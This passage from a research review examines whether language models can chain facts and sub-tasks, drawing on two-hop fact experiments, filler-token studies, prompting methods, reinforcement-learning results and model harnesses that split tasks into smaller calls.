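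The test consisted of two-hop questions about the 243 sets, such as where Russ's spouse was born. All four models had learned the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the right answer was no more probable than an answer taken at random from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong order. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so bad ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50%. They forced the right order by training only Llama's lower layers on the first facts and only its higher layers on the second, but the model still failed. They also trained it to represent the bridge entity internally, which it learned to do for the training questions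 but not for new ones.

Storing the facts in the right order is evidently not enough. Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model a representation of Hay suited to producing her name, while looking up her birthplace requires a representation like the one the model forms when it reads her name. Zhang and colleagues found support for this in small transformers. When their model answered a question about a single fact, its upper layers did little more than convert a finished result into output, and a simple linear formula reproduced the layers' effect almost perfectly. Training on separate facts had therefore done little to train those layers to look anything up.

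### When one fact is natural or both appear together

Balesni and colleagues also tried easier conditions. In the last row of the table, the second fact is one the model learned in pretraining.

| First fact | Second fact | Where the model met them | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Invented | Separate training documents | Chance |
| Invented | Invented | Same training document | Above chance |
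| Invented | Invented | The prompt, among ten unrelated sets | Above chance |
| Invented | Natural | Fine-tuning and pretraining | About 20% |

The success with shared documents is weak evidence of reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when both facts appear in one document, the model learns that "Russ" predicts "Showing". SOCRATES was built to exclude this kind of shortcut. When both facts are in the prompt, the model has to connect them but doesn't need to retrieve either from its weights.

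The evidence in the last row is more convincing. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small datasets, each linking about 20 fictional people to real things. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions, such as who created her favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, such as who created Scala, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. Assuming it answered correctly only when it could recall the real fact, it combined the two facts in about 31% of the cases where it could recall both.

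Balesni and colleagues consider shortcuts impossible here because no pretraining text could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala. That may be slightly too strong, because another of their examples gives Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, which a model might guess from her Finnish surname. However, her surname would not help a model guess her favourite programming language.

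This experiment is the main reason Balesni and colleagues softened their conclusion. When the paper first appeared in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, they stressed in the abstract that models "completely fail" at some latent reasoning. In the current version, they describe models as "undeniably capable" of it. They now warn about spurious failures as well as spurious successes. Spurious failures arise when an experiment differs too much from how large models normally learn. For example, they acknowledge that each of their bridge entities appeared in only one two-hop fact, which may have given the models too little reason to learn a general method.

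The researchers could not explain why one natural fact makes such a difference, but the experiments on exposure suggest an answer. Small transformers that have seen a fact only in isolation can learn to use it as the first hop, but they usually fail when they need it as the second. In all 17 datasets, the invented fact is the first hop. The second hop here is the identity of Scala's creator, and pretraining may well have given the model practice at using that fact as a second hop.

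### Questions linked by numbers

Newer models do much better on natural facts. In January 2026 Greenblatt tested commercial models on questions whose facts are so unrelated that few texts would mention them together. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) later extended part of this work to models with public weights.

Most of Greenblatt's questions use a number to link the facts. In one, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. In a three-hop question, the model must name the state flower of the nth state to join the US, where n is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

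Greenblatt built the questions to limit guessing and shortcuts:

- Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%.
- No question uses the same type of step twice, which rules out asking for the element whose atomic number is that of oxygen.
- The dataset avoids descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson.

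Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Nearly all the errors it made without written steps must therefore come from failing to combine the facts.

Greenblatt also tried adding filler tokens, which carry no information about the question. The filler in the table is the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

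| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

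Gemini's scores are less certain because its developer does not let users turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong and limited responses to 20 tokens, but some reasoning could still have gone unreported. He put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

Scores also depend on the choice of facts. On a set of two-hop questions with more familiar facts, Opus 4's score with filler rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

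Two further experiments suggest that models have more trouble chaining facts than combining facts they can look up independently. In one, the models had to add two independent numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Leonhard Euler died. Gemini scored 89.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, Gemini fell to 36.0% and Opus 4.5 to 7.3%. Small transformers can similarly compare two withheld facts but cannot chain them.

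In the other experiment, the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of four-hop questions. It could follow a chain of facts without writing anything down, but had difficulty retrieving a fact from its weights partway through.

### What happens across filler tokens

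Each filler token gives a standard transformer another position at which to compute, but does not lengthen the chain of steps it can carry out. Unlike a written intermediate step, a filler token does not feed the bridge entity back into the first layer.

Brauer and colleagues tested filler on two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table shows their accuracy with and without filler.

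| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Two hops | Last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Values given in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

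The largest gains were on the equations, which require no recall of facts. As filler, dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because those positions cannot receive information about a question that comes later. Qwen 3 480B, another large model, improved slightly on the two-hop task but not on addition.

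Brauer and colleagues converted the internal representations at these positions into token probabilities to see what the models did there. When DeepSeek added numbers from two facts, the first number was most readable early in the filler and the second later. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were still readable but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

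A number that can be read from the model's representations might still play no part in its answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of one-fact questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored representations at the filler positions from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore carry information that the model uses, though usually not enough to determine the answer by themselves.

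The equations also show how filler differs from chain of thought. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as when DeepSeek answered without filler, but they were spread over more positions. With chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the view that filler lets a model compute at more positions without giving it more steps.

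### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains than the models Greenblatt tested. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts. Each model had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of each model's 540 answers.

In four of the prompts, the model has to finish by identifying the inventor an international airport is named after, counting the letters in the surname and naming the element with that atomic number. These prompts differ in how many steps come before that. In the table, each lookup or letter count is one step.

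| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, which the airport serves | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, and its farthest-downstream capital | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, and the longest river flowing through it | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for Sol, and describes the study as unsystematic. Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question, not how well it handles chains of that length in general. A model could also guess the inventor without working through the geography, because few international airports are named after inventors. Astra probably did not rely on this guess alone, because a guess that ignored the starting point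 would succeed equally often in all four rows.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports an even higher result. Without written steps, Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a task called n-hop lookup, including those with ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The task may not have required recall from memory. If it supplied the facts in the prompt, as Greenblatt's tables did, it tested only whether the model could follow the chain of facts.

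Filler could not improve a perfect score on that task, but 500 filler tokens raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, however, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

Subramani suggests that Astra does well because it is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. This would match the results from small transformers with shared weights, but Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats the architecture as a rumour. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. Subramani finds this unsatisfying because it does not explain how the model could perform more steps.

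### A general ability or wide coverage

A model with a general ability to chain facts could use any fact it knows at any point in a chain, whereas a model relying on wide training coverage could do so only with facts that had already appeared in combinations during training. The two would be hard to tell apart in ordinary use, because a large model's training text combines an enormous number of facts.

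Greenblatt's results show that models can combine facts that have probably never appeared together. This rules out simple recall for most of his questions, but the models may still depend on coverage, meaning that each second fact has already served as the second hop in some other training question. Small transformers can answer new pairings under that condition. Gemini could answer the question about Tesla in the same way if its training text had often required it to get from an unstated number to an element.

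Evidence for coverage comes from facts that have never been part of a combination. GPT-4o could not chain two invented facts from separate documents, even after training on hundreds of worked examples with other invented facts. Karmim and colleagues found the same failure in small models pretrained from scratch, for people who never appeared in combined contexts, so any difference in how fine-tuning and pretraining store facts cannot be the whole explanation. The contrast between countries and years in SOCRATES also suggests that the ability to combine facts depends on the kind of fact.

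Astra's longer chains are harder to explain by coverage alone. In an ordinary transformer, a fact needed at the fifth step must be available in later layers than one needed at the second, and the small models that learned three-hop and four-hop questions needed far more training data for each extra hop. Either Astra's training included an extraordinary amount of practice on long chains, or the model can reuse at one step what it learned at another. Reuse would be closer to a general ability, and looping would be one way to achieve it.

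Greenblatt and Subramani tested models only on facts the models had already learned. In a more decisive experiment, researchers would fine-tune a model like Astra on an invented second fact, such as a nickname for each chemical element, always giving the element's name and never its atomic number. They would then ask for the nickname of element 86, with no written steps. The model would have to get from 86 to radon, a link it has already learned, and from radon to a nickname it has never had to use as a second hop. It should succeed if its ability is general, but if that ability depends on coverage, it should fail even though it can name element 86 and give radon's nickname when asked separately.

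## Whether written steps, tools and further training solve the problem

Many failures on two-hop questions disappear when a model can write out its steps, as they did for GPT-3 with self-ask prompting. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as composition. Some argue that it does, because the model worked out what it needed and combined the results, even if it did so in writing, as a person does when multiplying large numbers. Others argue that the written steps break an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces, so the model never has to handle a new combination.

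Any such solution involves splitting the task, solving the parts and joining the results. The first view is hard to reject if the model does all three, but if a person or a program does the splitting and joining, the model may have solved only familiar parts.

### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2023), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used separate prompts for splitting and solving. On SCAN, one prompt has eight worked examples of splitting a command, and the other has 14 worked examples of translating commands into actions. The method handles "look opposite right thrice after walk" as follows:

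1. The model splits the command into "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk".
2. It translates "look opposite right" as `"TURN RIGHT" * 2 + "LOOK"`.
3. With that answer now in the prompt, it translates "look opposite right thrice" as `("TURN RIGHT" * 2 + "LOOK") * 3`.
4. It translates "walk" as `"WALK"`.
5. With all these answers in the prompt, it translates the full command as `"WALK" + ("TURN RIGHT" * 2 + "LOOK") * 3`. The walking comes first because of "after".
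6. A short script expands this expression into ten actions.

On SCAN's length split, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought. Both prompts used the same compact notation and the same 14 translation examples, which Zhou and colleagues wrote to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. The model therefore scored low with chain of thought because it lacked a way to split the command, not because rules were missing or the written answer was too long.

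The model then learned a method from eight examples, so people had shown it how to do the hardest part. It still had to apply the method to thousands of new commands and join the results, and it made only 13 mistakes. In seven, it treated "after" as "and". In the other six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice", for instance by repeating a fourfold action nine times in total instead of twelve.

The method worked so well partly because SCAN's 13-word vocabulary is small enough for 14 examples to cover the meaning of every command, which would be impossible for English.

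### Long calculations

Written steps did not always help. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem that involved choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included every intermediate step.

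Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculation familiar from training. To multiply 49 by 7, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3, carries the 6, and adds it to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, which makes the answer 343. A model that has often seen some of these steps together can reproduce them without a general method. Consistent with this, the partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. This is only a correlation, but another result also suggests that the models did not rely on the steps they wrote out. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of correct final answers followed at least one mistake in those steps.

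The paper's other argument concerns compounding errors. If each step is right 95% of the time, mistakes are independent and the model never recovers from one, the chance of completing 20 steps correctly is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would be 98%. The argument applies to any fallible process, including a person working on paper, so it does not identify a special weakness in transformers. It also depends heavily on the assumption about recovery. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a new mistake at each step and $c$ the chance that a step repairs an earlier one. Over a long chain, the success rate then settles at

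$$\frac{c}{c + \epsilon}.$$

With a 5% chance of error at each step ($\epsilon$) and a 20% chance of recovering from an earlier error ($c$), accuracy levels off at 80%, however long the chain becomes. Dziri and colleagues assumed that $c$ was very small because a model would recover only by luck, which is a poor assumption for a model that checks its work.

### Chained school mathematics problems

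Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In their example, the model first works out that there are six female unicorns in Scotland. The second problem uses that number as the volume of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter of the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's locker is 48 cubic inches.

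Hosseini and colleagues multiplied each model's accuracies on the two kinds of problem to get an expected score on pairs that combine them. Most models scored lower than expected, even though they could write out their reasoning. The shortfall was 2 to 12 times larger in cheaper models than in more expensive ones from the same family. A 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for mathematics scored above 80% on competition problems but below 60% on the pairs.

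Memorised test questions do not seem to explain this, because most models did about equally well when the researchers changed a number in the original problem. Some models overlooked details of the first problem when a second one followed it. Others solved the first problem correctly but made mistakes on the second. An unrelated first problem did little harm, so the main difficulty arose when the second problem depended on the first.

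Asking for a Python program instead of prose generally raised scores, especially for smaller models. A program passes the first answer to the second calculation exactly and does the arithmetic without errors, so part of this gain comes from the tool.

### Where models now stand

Models have since become far better at long chains of reasoning. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as an example of a superhuman task that models can do. A model that made uncorrected mistakes in 5% of its steps could not produce a long proof. The scores in *Faith and Fate* are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models today.

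Smaller or older models can still make mistakes when combining parts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, used GPT-5.4 to break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps. They tested six models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3.1, on each step alone and on the whole problem with increasing amounts of help. In 33 to 48% of the problems, a model could solve each tested step but not the whole problem, even when given the steps and all their answers. Removing likely grading errors lowered this to 24 to 37%.

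These percentages do not apply to mathematics in general, because Wang and colleagues chose problems that one small model had failed despite solving the steps. They also left out the final step, in which the model joins the intermediate results, because testing it would have revealed the answer. That step might itself be hard. In one striking case, Qwen3-8B solved both steps of a problem in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times when given the answers to both steps. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the whole problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

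### Rewarding whole answers

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the correct output one token at a time. Fu and Liu tested outcome-level reinforcement learning, in which the model instead produces eight complete answers to each training question. A program scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, using the better of two scoring methods.

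| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length split | 11.9% | 23.4% |
| SCAN, "turn left" split | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| GeoQuery, new question patterns | 50.4% | 52.5% |
| GeoQuery, longer questions | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CFQ, average of the hard splits | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Giving partial credit for the right symbols or the right pattern worked about as well as rewarding only perfect answers.

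A further test suggests that the doubling on SCAN's length split came mostly from the model choosing answers it could already produce, not from new ability. Given ten attempts at each command, the ordinary fine-tuned model produced at least one right answer 23.8% of the time, compared with 24.4% after reinforcement learning. Fu and Liu also found that the ordinary model's mistakes contained more of the short sequences that were common in its training data, so reinforcement learning seems to have weakened its tendency to copy frequent patterns.

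Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can improve composition if the training includes some combined tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations improved models substantially if they had already seen worked examples of two-part chains, but not at all if they had seen only single calculations. The paper notes a tension with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

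Training on short chains of problems can improve accuracy on longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, whereas training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Similarly, models answering two-hop questions had difficulty combining facts that had appeared only in isolation.

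A longer chain may only require repeating the same operation, so it is a weaker test than a new structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested length and structure separately with a number game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. An expression such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) has two balanced halves, while 8 − (2 × (7 − 3)) has most of its structure on the right. Reinforcement learning helped models handle more numbers and arrangements they had not practised, but they remained unreliable on expressions like the second. One possible reason is that a model writing such an expression from left to right must choose the first number before it has worked out the rest.

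### Several tasks in one prompt

A model may also fail on a combined task because it puts too little effort into each part. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated questions into one prompt, using only questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on difficult science questions when it received ten at once. Independent errors cannot account for a drop of this size. Nearly all responses stayed within the models' length limits, so running out of space did not cause it either.

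In the open models whose reasoning the researchers could measure, the models wrote less about each question as the number of questions grew. If $k$ is the number of questions, the share of the original reasoning that each one received was roughly

$$k^{-0.54}$$

in the median case. With ten questions, each received about 29% of the reasoning it had received alone. Every question lost about the same proportion, which did little harm to easy questions but left too little for those that needed long reasoning. Factual questions with one-word answers did not suffer at all.

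Li and colleagues also compared three training stages of one small model, OLMo 3 7B. The version trained with reinforcement learning shortened its reasoning as much as the earlier versions but lost less accuracy as a result. The further training had not taught it to divide its effort sensibly.

The questions were independent, so the model never had to use one answer to find another. The experiment does not measure composition in the sense that COGS or multi-hop questions do, but it does show that a model can solve every part alone and fail on the whole for reasons other than difficulty joining the parts. Li and colleagues suggest giving demanding steps to separate copies of the model, each with a fresh prompt.

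### Programs that divide the work

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab base their method, the Recursive Language Model, on that idea. It places a language model inside a harness, a program that selects the model's input, runs the code it writes and returns the results. The harness stores a long input outside the prompt. The main model then writes Python code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model and combines the answers.

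For example, one task requires labelling many short texts and drawing a conclusion from all the labels. The main model can write a loop that sends the texts out in batches and counts the returned labels. If the input is eight times longer, the loop runs more often, but each call still receives a batch of ordinary size. Zhang and colleagues call such a task locally in-distribution, because every call is familiar even though the whole task is new.

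Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, both with and without a harness that let it run code and make further model calls. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Training without the harness improved scores on the short tasks but much less on the long ones, while training with it improved both. With a harness that could run code but not make further model calls, the model did well when code alone could solve the task, but performed poorly when each piece required a judgement about meaning.

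Strategies also transferred between subjects. A model trained to find texts with a similar writing style did better at finding similar mathematics problems, since both tasks involve comparing and ranking many documents. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, tested whether a trained model would also apply a learned strategy to tasks it did not suit. The trained model never did so more often than the untrained one.

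The benefits were less consistent on eight harder benchmarks that did not directly match the training tasks. The table gives average scores.

| | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| In the harness, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| In the harness, after reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| In the harness, after reinforcement learning on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
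| In the harness, after copying worked solutions to artificial tasks | – | 58.5 |

The harness made the older Qwen3 model perform worse, and training on short tasks only made up for that loss. The newer model gained much more from the harness than from that training. Some of its gain came from having access to the input, because one benchmark uses a collection of about 456 million tokens, far too many for a prompt.

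The best score also depended on help from Claude Opus 5.5, which proposed a way of dividing each benchmark's task from examples and built artificial practice tasks that called for the same approach. The model being trained then learned from solutions that followed this approach. It could evidently apply the strategies to new material, but it had not discovered them itself.

In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave this trained model four tasks in a row, each of which had to be solved before the next one appeared. The model had solved 97.5% of the tasks individually, so it should have completed about 90% of the sequences, though this estimate may be slightly too high because the researchers had chosen tasks that the model solved reliably. It completed 55.2%, which suggests that it combined its skills much less reliably than it used them one at a time. A hint to hand the remaining tasks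 to a fresh copy of itself lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%.

### Who does the composing

The table compares these methods by who or what does each part of the work. It also includes the prompts that Drozdov and colleagues designed for COGS.

| Method | Splitting the task | Solving the parts | Joining the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most prompting on SCAN | Model, after eight worked examples | Model | Model, with earlier answers supplied by a program |
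| Drozdov and colleagues' prompts for COGS | Model, in stages designed by people | Model | Model, with examples chosen by a program |
| Python solutions to chained problems | Already done in the question | Code written by the model | Code written by the model |
| Recursive Language Model | Model, which writes the code | Fresh model calls, or code | Code written by the model |

In the last case, where the model writes a program, the complete system generalises to longer tasks. The model has to write a suitable program, but a Python loop works for any number of pieces, so the network itself need not generalise to longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, describing their subject as composition in text rather than inside the network.

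Their explanation is also partly circular. They count a call as familiar if the model can solve it reliably, without checking whether the training data contained anything like it, so it is not surprising that a system made of familiar calls succeeds. Their finding that the main model wrote similar code for short and long tasks is better evidence, because it does not depend on whether the calls succeeded.

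A test of the model itself should allow it to write as much as it likes, since people also use paper. But nobody should show it how to divide the task, and no outside program should divide it or carry results from one part to the next. Researchers could teach a model the words and rules of an unpublished artificial language while withholding certain combinations of structures. They would then measure its accuracy on every part alone, including the final joining step, and on the whole under three conditions:

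- with no help
- with a correct list of the parts
- with a list taken from a different problem

The model would have learned to compose if, without help, it did about as well as its accuracy on the parts predicts, both on new structures and on longer chains. If it succeeded only when given the correct list of steps, it could carry out a composition but not work out the steps itself.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 38 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed. The model solved 17 when given the correct list of steps, and five when given either a list from another problem or general advice to break the problem down. It seems to have lacked a plan for many of these problems, although the lists may also have supplied mathematical ideas it didn't have. Testing the model on an artificial language with known rules would remove that uncertainty.
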